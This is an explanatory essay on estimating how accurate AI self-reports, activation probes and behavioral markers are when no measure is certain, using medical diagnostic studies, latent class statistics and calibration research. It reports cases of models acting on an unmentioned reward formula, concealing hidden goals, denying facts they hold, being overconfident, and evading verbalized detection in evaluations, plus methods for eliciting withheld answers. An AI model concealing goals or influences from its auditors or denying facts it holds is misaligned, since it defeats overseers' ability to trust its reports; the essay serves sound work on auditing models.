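Behavior can show that something influenced a model even when the model doesn't mention it. In one experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number. The system prompt (instructions given before the conversation) contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number. Comparing the two conditions establishes the influence without access to activations.

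Bazzani and Mossing used the same logic to create a reference standard. They marked a wrong answer in a multiple-choice test to look like a hint, and when Qwen3-8B got the question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether the answer changed. None of their improvements to the NLA clearly helped it identify when the hint had mattered. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. If so, repeating the task under changed conditions is a better marker than activations of whether something influenced the answer.

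Behavioral markers also need a cut-off for how often a model must do something before it counts. Even then, the result may hold only under the exact conditions tested. The results of the odd-number experiment changed with small details of the prompt, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce them through Anthropic's public interface.

The chain of thought is easy to read, and the investigator doesn't have to guess which token to examine. In the blackmail evaluation, it revealed suspicions that the NLA missed. It would have revealed nothing in the seven evaluations where the model didn't verbalize its awareness, so finding no suspicion in the chain of thought is also weak evidence that the model had none. Training a model against any of these markers can weaken the marker without removing what it detected.

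### When the reference standard is an interview

Nicklasson and colleagues' study shows how cut-offs and time windows can affect which measure appears to be at fault. They studied 94 patients awaiting major bladder cancer surgery in Denmark, because heavy drinking before an operation raises the risk of complications. Trained staff reviewed the past week's drinking with each patient, and the limit for risky use was an average of two drinks a day, or 14 a week. These interviews were the reference standard for the blood and urine markers. The reported sensitivity and specificity were 56% and 100% for PEth, and 82% and 38% for CDT. They concluded that none of the markers was reliable enough and that interviews were preferable.

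The published figures can't be right as labelled. PEth was positive in 47 of the 81 patients who had the test. If its specificity were 100%, all 47 would be risky drinkers, and if its sensitivity were 56%, there would be 84 risky drinkers in all, more than the number of patients tested. The interviews had found at most 27 among the full 94. Everything fits if the two labels are swapped, perhaps because the software treated "not risky" as the positive result. These counts reproduce the published percentages for PEth:

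| | Interview: risky | Interview: not risky | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEth positive | 20 | 27 | 47 |
| PEth negative | 0 | 34 | 34 |
| Total | 20 | 61 | 81 |

PEth then has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 56%, and CDT has 38% and 82%. The predictive values are swapped too, which changes the advice to a surgeon. By the published figures, a positive PEth test proves risky drinking, and a negative test is only weak evidence against it. By the recalculated figures, a negative test nearly rules out risky drinking as the interview defines it, but fewer than half of the people who test positive are risky drinkers.

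The corrected table counts the 27 patients in its upper right cell as errors of the blood test, which still depends on the interview being right about them. Some were probably moderate drinkers, because the PEth cut-off is only 0.05 micromoles per liter, while excessive drinking corresponds to levels above 0.30. Others may have drunk heavily the week before last, which PEth can detect but the interview did not cover. The rest may have understated their drinking, as Nicklasson and colleagues say patients commonly do. CDT, by contrast, usually turns positive only after about five drinks a day for two weeks, so it would miss many patients who truthfully report drinking three a day.

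If PEth is the reference standard instead, the same four counts can be used to evaluate the interview. Its sensitivity is then 43% (20 of 47) and its specificity is 100%. This makes the interview look like a poor way to find drinkers, but the only change is which measure we assume is correct. Finding out how many of the other 27 understated their drinking would require at least one more measure, which would have its own errors.

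## Estimating accuracy when no measure is certain

Both the blood test and the interview in the Danish cancer study probably had some error. Statisticians can calculate how an imperfect reference standard affects the scores of other measures, and they have three main remedies. An investigator can combine several measures into a better reference, create cases whose true status is known in advance, or estimate the errors of all the measures together with a latent class model.

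In an invented example, an auditor examines 10,000 runs of a language model. The model pursues a goal that its user doesn't know about in 2,000 of them (a prevalence of 20%). For each run, the auditor asks the model whether it had such a goal, reads a probe, and checks whether the model took a step that would advance the goal.

| Measure | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
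| Probe | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Behavior | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The last column is Youden's index, J = sensitivity + specificity − 1. It is 1 for a perfect measure and 0 for one that is positive equally often whether or not the goal is present.

### What an imperfect reference does to the scores

Suppose the auditor doesn't know which runs involve a hidden goal and treats the probe's results as correct. The probe flags 1,600 of the 2,000 runs with the goal and 800 of the 8,000 runs without it. The language model reports a goal in 800 of the 1,600 correctly flagged runs and in 40 of the 800 falsely flagged ones. Its self-reports therefore appear to have a sensitivity of 840 / 2,400, or 35%, instead of 50%. Of the 1,560 denials that the auditor counts as false, 760 are correct. Their specificity also appears to be 92.6% instead of 95%.

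Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, derive the size of this error in general. If η is the prevalence, X the measure under study and Z the reference,

apparent Se − true Se = −(1 − η) × (1 − Sp_Z) × J_X / P(Z positive)

In the example this is −0.8 × 0.1 × 0.45 / 0.24 = −0.15. The formula assumes that errors in X and Z are independent, and under that assumption the apparent sensitivity is never too high. The error is zero if the reference never gives a false alarm, however many cases it misses. Missed cases instead lower the apparent specificity of the report, as happened with the hair tests in Warsaw.

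When hidden goals are rare, the error in estimated sensitivity is much larger, because most of the probe's alarms are false. If only one run in a hundred involved a hidden goal, the same report scored against the same probe would appear to have a sensitivity of 8%. An auditor might conclude that the language model almost never admits to a hidden goal, when it does so half the time.

### Combining measures into a composite

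A composite reference standard combines several imperfect measures by a fixed rule. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Underestimation of Self-Reported Smoking Prevalence in Korean Adolescents*, used one to check an anonymous school survey. About two weeks after the survey, they asked 1,059 of the students about smoking again, this time telling them that a urine test would follow. They counted students as smokers if they admitted smoking in the second survey or had at least 50 nanograms of cotinine per milliliter of urine.

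| Reference | Smokers | Of these, admitted smoking in the first survey | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in the second survey | 112 | 75 | 67.0% | 99.1% |
| Cotinine | 95 | 64 | 67.4% | 97.9% |
| Either | 120 | 75 | 62.5% | 99.0% |

The urine cotinine test was negative for 25 students who admitted smoking in the second survey, presumably because many of them smoked too rarely for it to detect. Eleven of the 25 had also admitted smoking in the first survey. If cotinine were the only reference, those eleven would count as non-smokers who had falsely claimed to smoke. The other fourteen had denied smoking in the first survey, and their denials would count as correct.

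The composite that Hwang and colleagues call a gold standard could still miss an occasional smoker who denied smoking both times. It probably missed some, because denial was most common among smokers with low cotinine levels. In the lowest third by cotinine level, 24 of 40 had denied smoking in the first survey, compared with 10 and 11 of 40 in the other two thirds. The survey's true sensitivity may therefore be below 62.5%.

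The "either" rule suits measures that miss many cases but rarely give false alarms. In the invented example it makes matters worse, because the probe and the behavioral test each flag 10% of the runs without a hidden goal, and the rule flags 19% of them.

| Reference for the report | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 50% | 95% |
| Probe | 35% | 92.6% |
| Probe or behavior positive | 29.9% | 94.2% |
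| Probe and behavior both positive | 47% | 90.5% |
| Probe, with behavior settling disagreements | 61.5% | 95.4% |

Requiring both measures to be positive removes most false alarms and brings the estimated sensitivity close to its true value, but it moves the estimated specificity further from its true value. Choosing a good rule requires some knowledge of how the measures err, which is often what the investigator is trying to find out.

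The last row shows a shortcut called discrepant analysis. The auditor accepts the result wherever report and probe agree, and uses the behavioral test only where they disagree. The auditor therefore never rechecks runs in which report and probe are both wrong, and the report is scored against a standard it helped to determine. The US Food and Drug Administration considers the method inappropriate for estimating sensitivity and specificity. Subtil and colleagues nevertheless found that it came closest to the truth in one realistic medical setting, mostly by overestimating where other methods underestimated. In a safety assessment, overestimating sensitivity is probably more harmful than underestimating it, because it makes denials look more reassuring than they are.

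### Creating cases with a known truth

Experimenters can avoid the problem by planting a hidden goal or injecting a known concept, so they know the correct answer before they ask the question.

Accuracy measured on models with planted goals may not hold for models whose goals arise by accident in ordinary training. An accidental goal may leave different traces in the activations, and a model that nobody has trained to conceal its goal may be more likely to disclose it. Planted cases are still useful for studying natural ones. For example, researchers can measure a probe's false alarm rate on models without a planted goal, and if that rate carries over, investigators have one fewer quantity to estimate.

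### Latent class models

A latent class model does without a reference. It treats the true status as an unobserved variable with two values, present and absent, and looks for the prevalence and error rates that best explain how often each combination of results occurs. For three measures, the probability of a combination is

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = η × A₁ × A₂ × A₃ + (1 − η) × B₁ × B₂ × B₃

For a positive result on measure j, Aⱼ is its sensitivity and Bⱼ is 1 minus its specificity. For a negative result, Aⱼ is 1 minus the sensitivity and Bⱼ is the specificity. In the invented example, the probability that all three measures are positive is

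0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0564

Multiplying the terms within each class assumes conditional independence. Among runs with a hidden goal, the probe must be equally likely to detect the goal whether the language model admits or denies having it. Among runs without a hidden goal, the probe's false alarm rate must likewise not depend on what the model reports. The measures still agree more often than chance across all runs, but only because they all respond to whether a hidden goal is present.

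The parameters are identifiable if only one set of values could have produced the observed frequencies. This requires at least as many independent facts as unknowns. Two yes-or-no measures give four combinations, but their frequencies must add up to 1, so they provide only three independent facts. There are five unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and the prevalence), so the parameters are not identifiable from these frequencies alone.

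| Design | Unknowns | Independent facts |
|---|---|---|
| Two measures, one population | 5 | 3 |
| Two measures, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three measures, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Four measures, one population | 9 | 15 |

With two measures in one population, many sets of error rates fit the data equally well, and a larger sample doesn't help. Designs with as many unknowns as independent results can be solved, but they leave no extra data for testing the assumptions. In *Latent class modeling to compare testing platforms for detection of antibodies*, Wiegand, Cooley and colleagues (2018) compared three blood tests for antibodies to chlamydia. With only yes-or-no results from the three tests, they could neither test the fit nor calculate confidence intervals.

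Adding an "indeterminate" category to each of the three tests produced 27 possible combinations of results instead of eight, which gave 26 independent proportions for estimating 13 unknowns. A two-class model fitted these data badly, and the analysis required a third class for indeterminate cases. The yes-or-no results could not have shown this poor fit. An auditor could similarly keep a middle band of probe scores and a separate category for answers such as "I'm not sure".

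### Recovering the report's accuracy without the truth

The following counts are all that the auditor sees of the 10,000 runs. For simplicity they match the expected frequencies exactly, without sampling noise.

| Report | Probe | Behavior | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | 564 |
| + | + | − | 276 |
| + | − | + | 176 |
| + | − | − | 384 |
| − | + | + | 636 |
| − | + | − | 924 |
| − | − | + | 824 |
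| − | − | − | 6,216 |

The report is positive in 14% of runs, the probe in 24% and behavior in 22%. The report and probe are both positive in 8.4% of runs. If they were independent, both would be positive in 0.14 × 0.24 = 3.36% of runs. The difference, 0.0504, is their covariance. The covariance is 0.0432 for the report and behavior, and 0.0672 for the probe and behavior.

Under conditional independence, each covariance has a simple form:

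covariance of measures i and j = η(1 − η) × Jᵢ × Jⱼ

For report and probe this is 0.16 × 0.45 × 0.70 = 0.0504, as observed. The auditor doesn't yet know η or any J, but can combine the three covariances so that the J values of the probe and behavior cancel:

√(0.0504 × 0.0432 / 0.0672) = 0.18 = J_report × √(η(1 − η))

Finding the prevalence takes one more fact, the frequency with which all three measures are positive. From it the auditor calculates the third central moment, which measures how far the three results depart from their averages together. With p for the share of runs in which the measures named in the subscript are all positive,

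p₁₂₃ − p₁₂p₃ − p₁₃p₂ − p₂₃p₁ + 2p₁p₂p₃ = 0.018144

This quantity equals η(1 − η)(1 − 2η) × J₁J₂J₃. Dividing it by the square root of the product of the three covariances, 0.012096, removes all the J values and gives V = 1.5. Subtil and colleagues give the solution for the prevalence:

η = ½ ± √(¼ − 1 / (4 + V²)) = 0.5 ± 0.3

The prevalence is therefore 0.2 or 0.8. If it is 0.2, √(η(1 − η)) is 0.4 and the report's J is 0.18 / 0.4 = 0.45. Its sensitivity is 0.14 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.50 and its specificity is 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.95. These are the correct values, and the auditor found them without knowing the true status of any run.

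The other solution swaps the labels, so a hidden goal is present in 80% of runs and all three measures are positive more often when the goal is absent. Both solutions predict exactly the same counts. Analysts usually choose the smaller prevalence because most conditions affect a minority, but this is a poor reason for a trait that might be common in language models. Knowing that at least one measure does better than chance is a better basis for choosing. All the covariances in the example are positive, so the other two measures must then also do better than chance, and the positive third moment implies a prevalence below one half.

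With real data, sampling noise can strongly affect the prevalence estimate. The estimate depends heavily on the number of runs that are positive on all three measures, which would be only about 11 in a study of 200 runs.

### When measures share their errors

Suppose now that the report and the probe tend to miss the same hidden goals. If their errors were independent, they would both miss the goal in 200 of the 2,000 runs that have one. Suppose they both miss it in 300, while the sensitivity of each stays the same. Their covariance within those 2,000 runs is then 0.05, which raises their overall covariance from 0.0504 to 0.0604. An auditor who still assumes conditional independence will attribute the additional agreement to accuracy. With the prevalence held fixed at 0.20, the results change as follows.

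| Measure | True J | Estimated J |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Probe | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Behavior | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Because the report and the probe tend to be wrong on the same cases, they look more accurate than they are, and the behavioral test looks less accurate because it disagrees with them. The distortion grows if the auditor also estimates the prevalence. The estimates are then 17% for the prevalence, 57% for the report's sensitivity and 91% for the probe's. These wrong values reproduce all eight counts exactly, so the auditor could not detect the error from the data.

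Shared false alarms can distort accuracy estimates more than shared misses when the condition is rare, because most runs then lack the condition. A covariance of only 0.02 among the 8,000 runs without a goal would raise the report's J to 0.52, again with the prevalence held fixed.

A probe trained on the language model's own answers is likely to share their errors. Whenever the model denies a goal that it has, the training data label that run "no goal". The probe then learns to give low scores to similar activations, so it will tend to miss the goals that the model denies. A probe trained on a judge's labels can also share errors with a behavioral measure if the same judge scores the behavior. It is safer to train the probe on labels from planted goals and to measure behavior with an action log instead of a judge.

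Evans (2022), in *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data*, advises choosing two classifiers that work on different principles, so that they don't err for the same reasons. His own example only partly follows this advice. It uses two different algorithms but trains both on the same labeled data, so any mistakes in the labels would affect both.

Statisticians can add the shared errors to the model as extra parameters, but three yes-or-no measures don't provide enough information to estimate them. Even with more measures, models with different patterns of dependence can fit equally well but give different accuracy estimates. Subtil and colleagues also found that modeling dependence that doesn't exist biases the estimates in the opposite direction from ignoring real dependence, sometimes by more. It is reasonable to repeat the calculation with several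 plausible covariances and report the range of results.

### What the latent class stands for

Even without any of these errors, the two classes may not match the condition the investigator has in mind, because the model is fitted only to explain the agreement among the measures. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, shows why the resulting estimates of the error rates tend to be too low.

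Suppose the measures depend on the true condition only through the latent class. Most cases without the condition belong to the "absent" class, but some belong to the "present" class, where a measure that beats chance is positive more often. The measure's actual false positive rate is an average over both groups of cases, so it is at least as high as the rate in the "absent" class alone, which is the latent class model's estimate. The same argument applies to false negatives.

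Spencer gives an example with three hearing tests on 666 people whose true status was known. The latent class model estimated the false positive rates at 13%, 13% and 31%, but the true rates were 40%, 36% and 54%.

Self-reports can show the same pattern. Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau (2008), in *Good item or bad—can latent class analysis tell?*, asked University of Maryland graduates three questions about poor grades and checked the answers against the university's records. The table gives the share of graduates with a D or F who did not report it.

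| Question | Missed, by the records | Missed, by the latent class model |
|---|---|---|
| Did you ever receive a D or F? | 26.2% | 2.1% |
| Did you ever receive an unsatisfactory or failing grade? | 59.0% | 45.1% |
| What was your worst grade? | 25.0% | 1.2% |

Graduates who concealed a poor grade probably did so each time, and a method that relies on agreement would count their consistent answers as accurate. The model did correctly identify the second question, which Kreuter and colleagues had deliberately made vague, as the worst. They conclude that such models are better at picking out a bad question than at estimating its error rates. Asking a language model the same thing in three ways would also risk counting consistent false answers as accurate.

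Biemer and Wiesen (2002), in *Measurement error evaluation of self-reported drug use*, had to rely on answers from one questionnaire, the US household drug survey of 1994 to 1996. They compared three measures of past-year marijuana use: a question about when the person last used it, a question about how often, and a combination of several other drug questions. Kreuter and colleagues report that the combined measure often disagreed with the other two and that, under the latent class model, this was due to false positives in the combined measure. They also report that the question about last use missed more users than the question about frequency, apparently because infrequent users denied use on the first question but admitted it on the second.

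These findings are useful for understanding the questions, but they can't show how many people denied drug use throughout the interview, because those people look exactly like non-users in the data. *Model-based estimation of drug use prevalence using item count data* applied a latent class correction to cocaine use and estimated a prevalence about 43% higher than self-reports did, but that estimate also depends on the assumptions about errors.

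Using separate sources reduces the risk that one person's concealment affects every measure. Van der Hoven, Allen and colleagues (2022), in *Determining antenatal medicine exposures in South African women*, compared what 967 pregnant women said about their medicines with clinicians' notes and electronic dispensing records. They fitted a separate latent class model for each type of medicine. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

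| Medicine | Women reporting use | Estimated true use | Sensitivity of self-report | Sensitivity of dispensing record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-line HIV drugs | 41.8% | 38.6% (35.6–42.5) | 94.5% (91.5–97.4) | 89.6% (85.5–93.2) |
| Antibiotics | 10.0% | 10.9% (3.7–24.8) | 48.0% (23.3–99.8) | 45.4% (37.0–99.8) |
| Painkillers | 52.2% | 13.0% (0–49.4) | 98.7% (60.2–100) | 35.2% (20.6–99.4) |

The intervals are narrow for HIV drugs, on which the three sources agreed well. For antibiotics they are so wide that self-report might detect anywhere from a quarter of users to nearly all of them. The antibiotic estimates are also inconsistent with each other. If 10.9% of women took antibiotics and 48% of those reported it, about 5% of all women should have reported taking them, but 10% did. This may be because the published figures are averages over resampled datasets that led to quite different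 solutions.

More than half of the women said they had taken a painkiller, but the model estimated true use at 13%, which would make most of those reports false. Painkillers are also sold over the counter, and the dispensing record doesn't include those purchases, so the latent class is probably closer to "received a painkiller from a clinic" than to "took a painkiller". The sources hardly agreed beyond chance on vitamins and supplements. The model estimated true use of these at 16%, although at least one source documented them for 97% of the women.

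All of these models passed the goodness-of-fit test that van der Hoven and colleagues used to check conditional independence. Passing is very weak evidence for that assumption, because a model with seven unknowns and seven facts to fit can usually reproduce the data almost perfectly whether or not the assumption is true.

### Two measures in two populations

Often an investigator has only a report and one marker. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that this can be enough if there are two populations with different prevalences. Each population supplies three independent frequencies, so there are six in total from which to estimate six unknowns, the four error rates and the two prevalences. Each measure must have the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations, and the two measures must be conditionally independent given the true state. *Repeated Measures Estimation of Measurement Bias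 for Self-Reported Drug Use* (Biemer and Witt, 1997) suggests the method for studies that compare self-reports with hair, urine or nail tests.

Equal error rates across groups are a strong assumption for self-reports, whose sensitivity differed greatly even between communities in Iran. An auditor of a language model might compare runs under two prompts, one of which makes a hidden goal more likely. But the prompt may also change how likely the model is to report a goal it has, as the Llama model's changing answers suggest.

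Such a model may reveal little even when its equations have a solution. Spencer describes a study of 411 American trials for burglary or car theft in which both the judge and the jury had given a verdict. Using the two crimes as its populations, the model estimated that juries acquitted 19% of guilty defendants, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. It also estimated that judges convicted none of the innocent, but with a standard error of 40 percentage points, so the data contained almost no information about how often judges convicted innocent defendants. It was also unclear whether "guilty" in the model meant that the defendant had committed the crime or that there was enough evidence to prove it.

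Machine-learning researchers have adapted the method to classifiers running on unlabeled data. Evans describes a version for two datasets, with the usual six unknowns, and a version for one dataset, with five. The data alone can't determine the five unknowns, so the one-dataset version also uses prior distributions, which represent how accurate the classifiers probably are before the data are analyzed. For the same reason, the priors influence the estimates however many cases one adds. In an example with 150 cases, Evans chose priors that reflect the classifiers' earlier performance on labeled data and obtained a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 96% for the main classifier.

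Evans's published margins of error are also too small. He gives the prevalence as 29.6% with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points, but the standard deviation would be about 3.7 points even if the true status of all 150 cases were known.

Slote and Lee (2024), in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, apply the two-population formulas to data that arrive continuously, updating the counts and estimates after each case. The solution contains a square root whose sign the data don't determine. This is the same label-swap ambiguity as before, and they choose the sign that gives plausible values. For some data, the number under the root is negative and the method produces no estimate.

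When only one population is available, Slote and Lee propose splitting it into two by grouping similar cases. This supplies the missing equations, but one group may be harder to classify than the other, which makes it doubtful that each classifier's error rates are the same in both groups. They say a goodness-of-fit test can check conditional independence. With two classifiers and two populations, however, the model has as many unknowns as equations, so the test can detect almost no violations.

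One imperfect yes-or-no measure ranks several language models correctly, even when its error rates are unknown, as long as those rates are the same for every model and J is above zero. This works because the share of positive results, η × J + (1 − specificity), then rises with the prevalence η. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) prove this in *LLMs Judging LLMs* for language models that grade other models' answers. They also prove that it fails in general for scales with three or more levels, even with unlimited data. They tested five benchmarks, and the rankings were robust to different assumptions about the judges on some, such as the science test GPQA, but not on the mathematics test Omni-MATH.

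The assumption of equal error rates is again the weak point for self-reports. The language model in the invented example has a hidden goal in 20% of runs and answers yes in 14%. Another model with the same specificity might have a hidden goal in only 15% of runs but answer yes in 80% of those runs. It would answer yes in about 16% of all runs, so ranking the models by how often they answer yes would wrongly suggest that it has a hidden goal more often.

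## What models say they know

A language model reports on its own knowledge when it says "I don't know" or attaches a percentage to an answer. The accuracy of such a report depends on four things that are easy to confuse: whether the model holds the fact, meaning that at least one prompt will bring it out; whether it can state the fact in reply to an ordinary question; whether it is willing to state it; and whether it is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

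A model can know a fact, state it correctly, or be well calibrated about it without doing all three. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that can answer where the band Oasis played its first gig but fails when asked which band played its first gig at that club. A Chinese model may describe the repression of Uyghurs accurately in one response and deny it in the next. A model that has never come across a fact can still be well calibrated about it if it gives its guess a low probability.

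A model's claims about what it knows are the easiest self-reports to check, because an investigator can look up the right answer, which usually isn't possible for claims about its goals or internal states. But a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model lacks the fact or knows it and failed to produce it.

### Facts a model holds but doesn't produce

Calderon and colleagues separate these two cases using only the model's behavior, so their method also works on models whose activations are not public. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model holds a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the answer, then asked it to continue the text or answer a question. To test whether it can state the fact, they asked four questions without the passage, two in the original direction and two reversed.

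GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro held 95 to 98% of the facts but could not directly state about a quarter to a third of them. When the models reasoned before answering, they still could not state 11 to 12%. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts a model held but could not state directly, and only 5 to 20% of those it did not appear to hold. This suggests that reasoning mostly helps models find stored facts, although some of the recovered answers may be inferences.

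Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because a model counts as holding a fact if it passes either of two tests, but as able to state it only if it passes all four. The definitions explain the multiple-choice results less easily. Reversed questions were harder than direct ones when the models had to produce the answer, but not when they only had to recognize it among four options. The gap was also largest for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro held 94.5% of the facts from rarely visited pages, but could directly state only 63.3% of those it held. When a model answers "I don't know" about an obscure fact, it may therefore hold the fact but be unable to state it at that moment.

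### Stated confidence

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and attaches a confidence to each answer.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 (70%) | 20 points |
| 60% | 50 | 30 (60%) | 0 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Here it is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0.

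AUROC measures how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which is different from calibration. In the example, the AUROC is about 0.55, barely better than chance. If the model's stated confidence were 70% wherever it is now 90%, its ECE would fall to zero but its AUROC would stay the same, because the ranking of its answers would not change.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) asked three models questions about news events. They compared the models' stated confidence with the output of probes trained to predict whether an answer would turn out to be correct. One model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, had special training in forecasting.

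| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The forecaster was nearly calibrated at stated confidence levels below 50% and overconfident above that. Its forecasts at 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those at 75% were right 44% of the time.

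All three probes were better calibrated than the models' stated confidence, but this doesn't show that the models contain a more accurate estimate than the one they report. The probes were trained on thousands of answers already marked right or wrong. The forecaster's probe was no better than its stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. Anyone with the same record of past results could probably get much of the same benefit by reading the forecaster's "93%" as 70%.

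A test on mathematics problems supports this reading. Sarfati and colleagues used a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence, and also rescaled the confidence it stated. After rescaling, its ECE was 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143. The probe was still better at picking out correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.929. The best alternative, which used the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its response, had an AUROC of 0.865.

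The GLM results are better evidence of unreported information because those probes also had a higher AUROC. Some of this advantage may have come from reasoning text that already contained an answer or a probability. Without those cases, the advantage was 0.11 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, and the second could be due to chance.

Small models' stated confidence can be much less reliable. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that average stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points in the models it audited. Gemma 3 4B was right 15.7% of the time and had an ECE of 0.783, close to the 0.843 it would have had if it had stated 100% confidence every time. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage.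 Probes on the same questions reach an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8, while stated confidence is close to chance.

A model's activations also seem to carry information about its accuracy before anyone asks how confident it is. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) recorded activations while a model answered questions under a prompt that didn't mention confidence. A linear probe's predictions correlated at 0.80 with how often the model got each question right over repeated attempts. Steering along a different direction, the one associated with stated confidence, raised or lowered the confidence the model reported. A model's stated confidence may therefore depend on something other than its best internal estimate of its accuracy.

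A model's stated confidence can also depend on when it is asked. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' stated confidence was generally better calibrated after they solved a problem than before. The difference was larger for logic and mathematics than for factual recall. In Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting questions, a larger version of the forecaster stated almost the same confidence whether or not it had reasoned first.

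Fewer calibration figures are public for the largest commercial models, but these models are still sometimes overconfident. Anthropic reported in July 2026 a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Declining to answer is also a report about knowledge, and Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5. Anthropic found that this led to more correct answers and more incorrect ones, with little change in the overall score.

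### When an answer and a probe disagree

A probe can also score whether a particular claim is true, and its result sometimes contradicts the model's answer. Some researchers took this as a sign that models lie. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, asked what else could explain it. They compared the answers of two early models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with linear probes on three sets of questions, and described three kinds of disagreement:

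- **Confabulation:** the model is confident and wrong, while the probe is unsure.
- **Heterogeneity:** the model does better on some questions and the probe on others.
- **"Deception":** the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. Liu and colleagues keep the quotation marks because this pattern alone doesn't establish any intent.

Most disagreements were of the first two kinds. Only one dataset had many cases of the "deception" pattern, and the probe also made many errors there. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration on uncertain answers. On science questions, GPT-J's answers were right 84.1% of the time and the probe's 88.6%. A weighted average of the two reached 90.5%, so each had information the other lacked.

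The probes also had an advantage because they were trained on many labelled examples, while the models were given none. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL itself on correct answers, its answers became more accurate than the original model's probe on two of the three datasets. These models are very old, so the proportions may not hold for current ones, but the alternative explanations still apply.

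A probe that labels single claims true or false may only detect that the model is uncertain. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore used a stricter test, in which the probe had to rank many possible answers to the same question. They define a model's knowledge of a fact, relative to some way of scoring answers, as

K = correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all such pairs

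They call a model's knowledge hidden when a score based on its activations gives a higher average K than any score based on its output probabilities. One test question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Two correct and four incorrect candidate answers made eight pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. Gemma 2 9B's probability of producing each answer ranked three pairs correctly. Its probability of calling each answer true, when asked to check it, ranked five correctly, and the activation-based probe ranked all eight correctly. The model never produced the answer "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

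The probe's K was on average 40% higher than that of the best output-based score, across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

This is better evidence of unexpressed knowledge than a single disagreement between answer and probe, because the probe could not identify which of several companies makes the bus from general uncertainty alone. It is not evidence of concealment. The models showed more knowledge when asked to check an answer than when asked to produce one, and Calderon and colleagues suggest that a suitable context might bring out still more. "Hidden" here means that the tested outputs did not reveal the knowledge, though other prompts might.

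### Facts that models deny

Unwillingness is easier to study when training has taught a model to withhold facts it can state. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies Chinese models that often refuse or give false answers on topics such as Falun Gong and the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The models sometimes answer the same questions correctly, so they apparently hold at least some of the facts. Their developers trained them this way for ordinary release, which makes them a more natural test than model organisms.

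The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 topics and kept the 100 on which Qwen3-32B was least accurate. They used 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test. For the reference standard, they extracted more than 1,500 facts from GPT-4.1-mini's answers and had another model verify them. A language model judge then marked whether each response stated, omitted or contradicted each fact. Because they selected questions that produced many falsehoods, the results don't estimate how often these models give false answers in general.

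They tested several ways of getting honest answers from Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

| Technique | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text completion | The model continues a document in which an "unbiased AI" corrects a censored one | Among the most effective |
| Examples in the prompt | The model first sees 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions | Among the most effective |
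| Honesty training | Researchers train the model on honest answers about unrelated topics | Among the most effective, especially for the smaller model |
| Prefilled answer | Researchers write the opening words of the model's answer | More true facts, but also more falsehoods from the smaller model |
| Prefilled user message | The model continues a message in the user's voice | Less honest than ordinary questioning |

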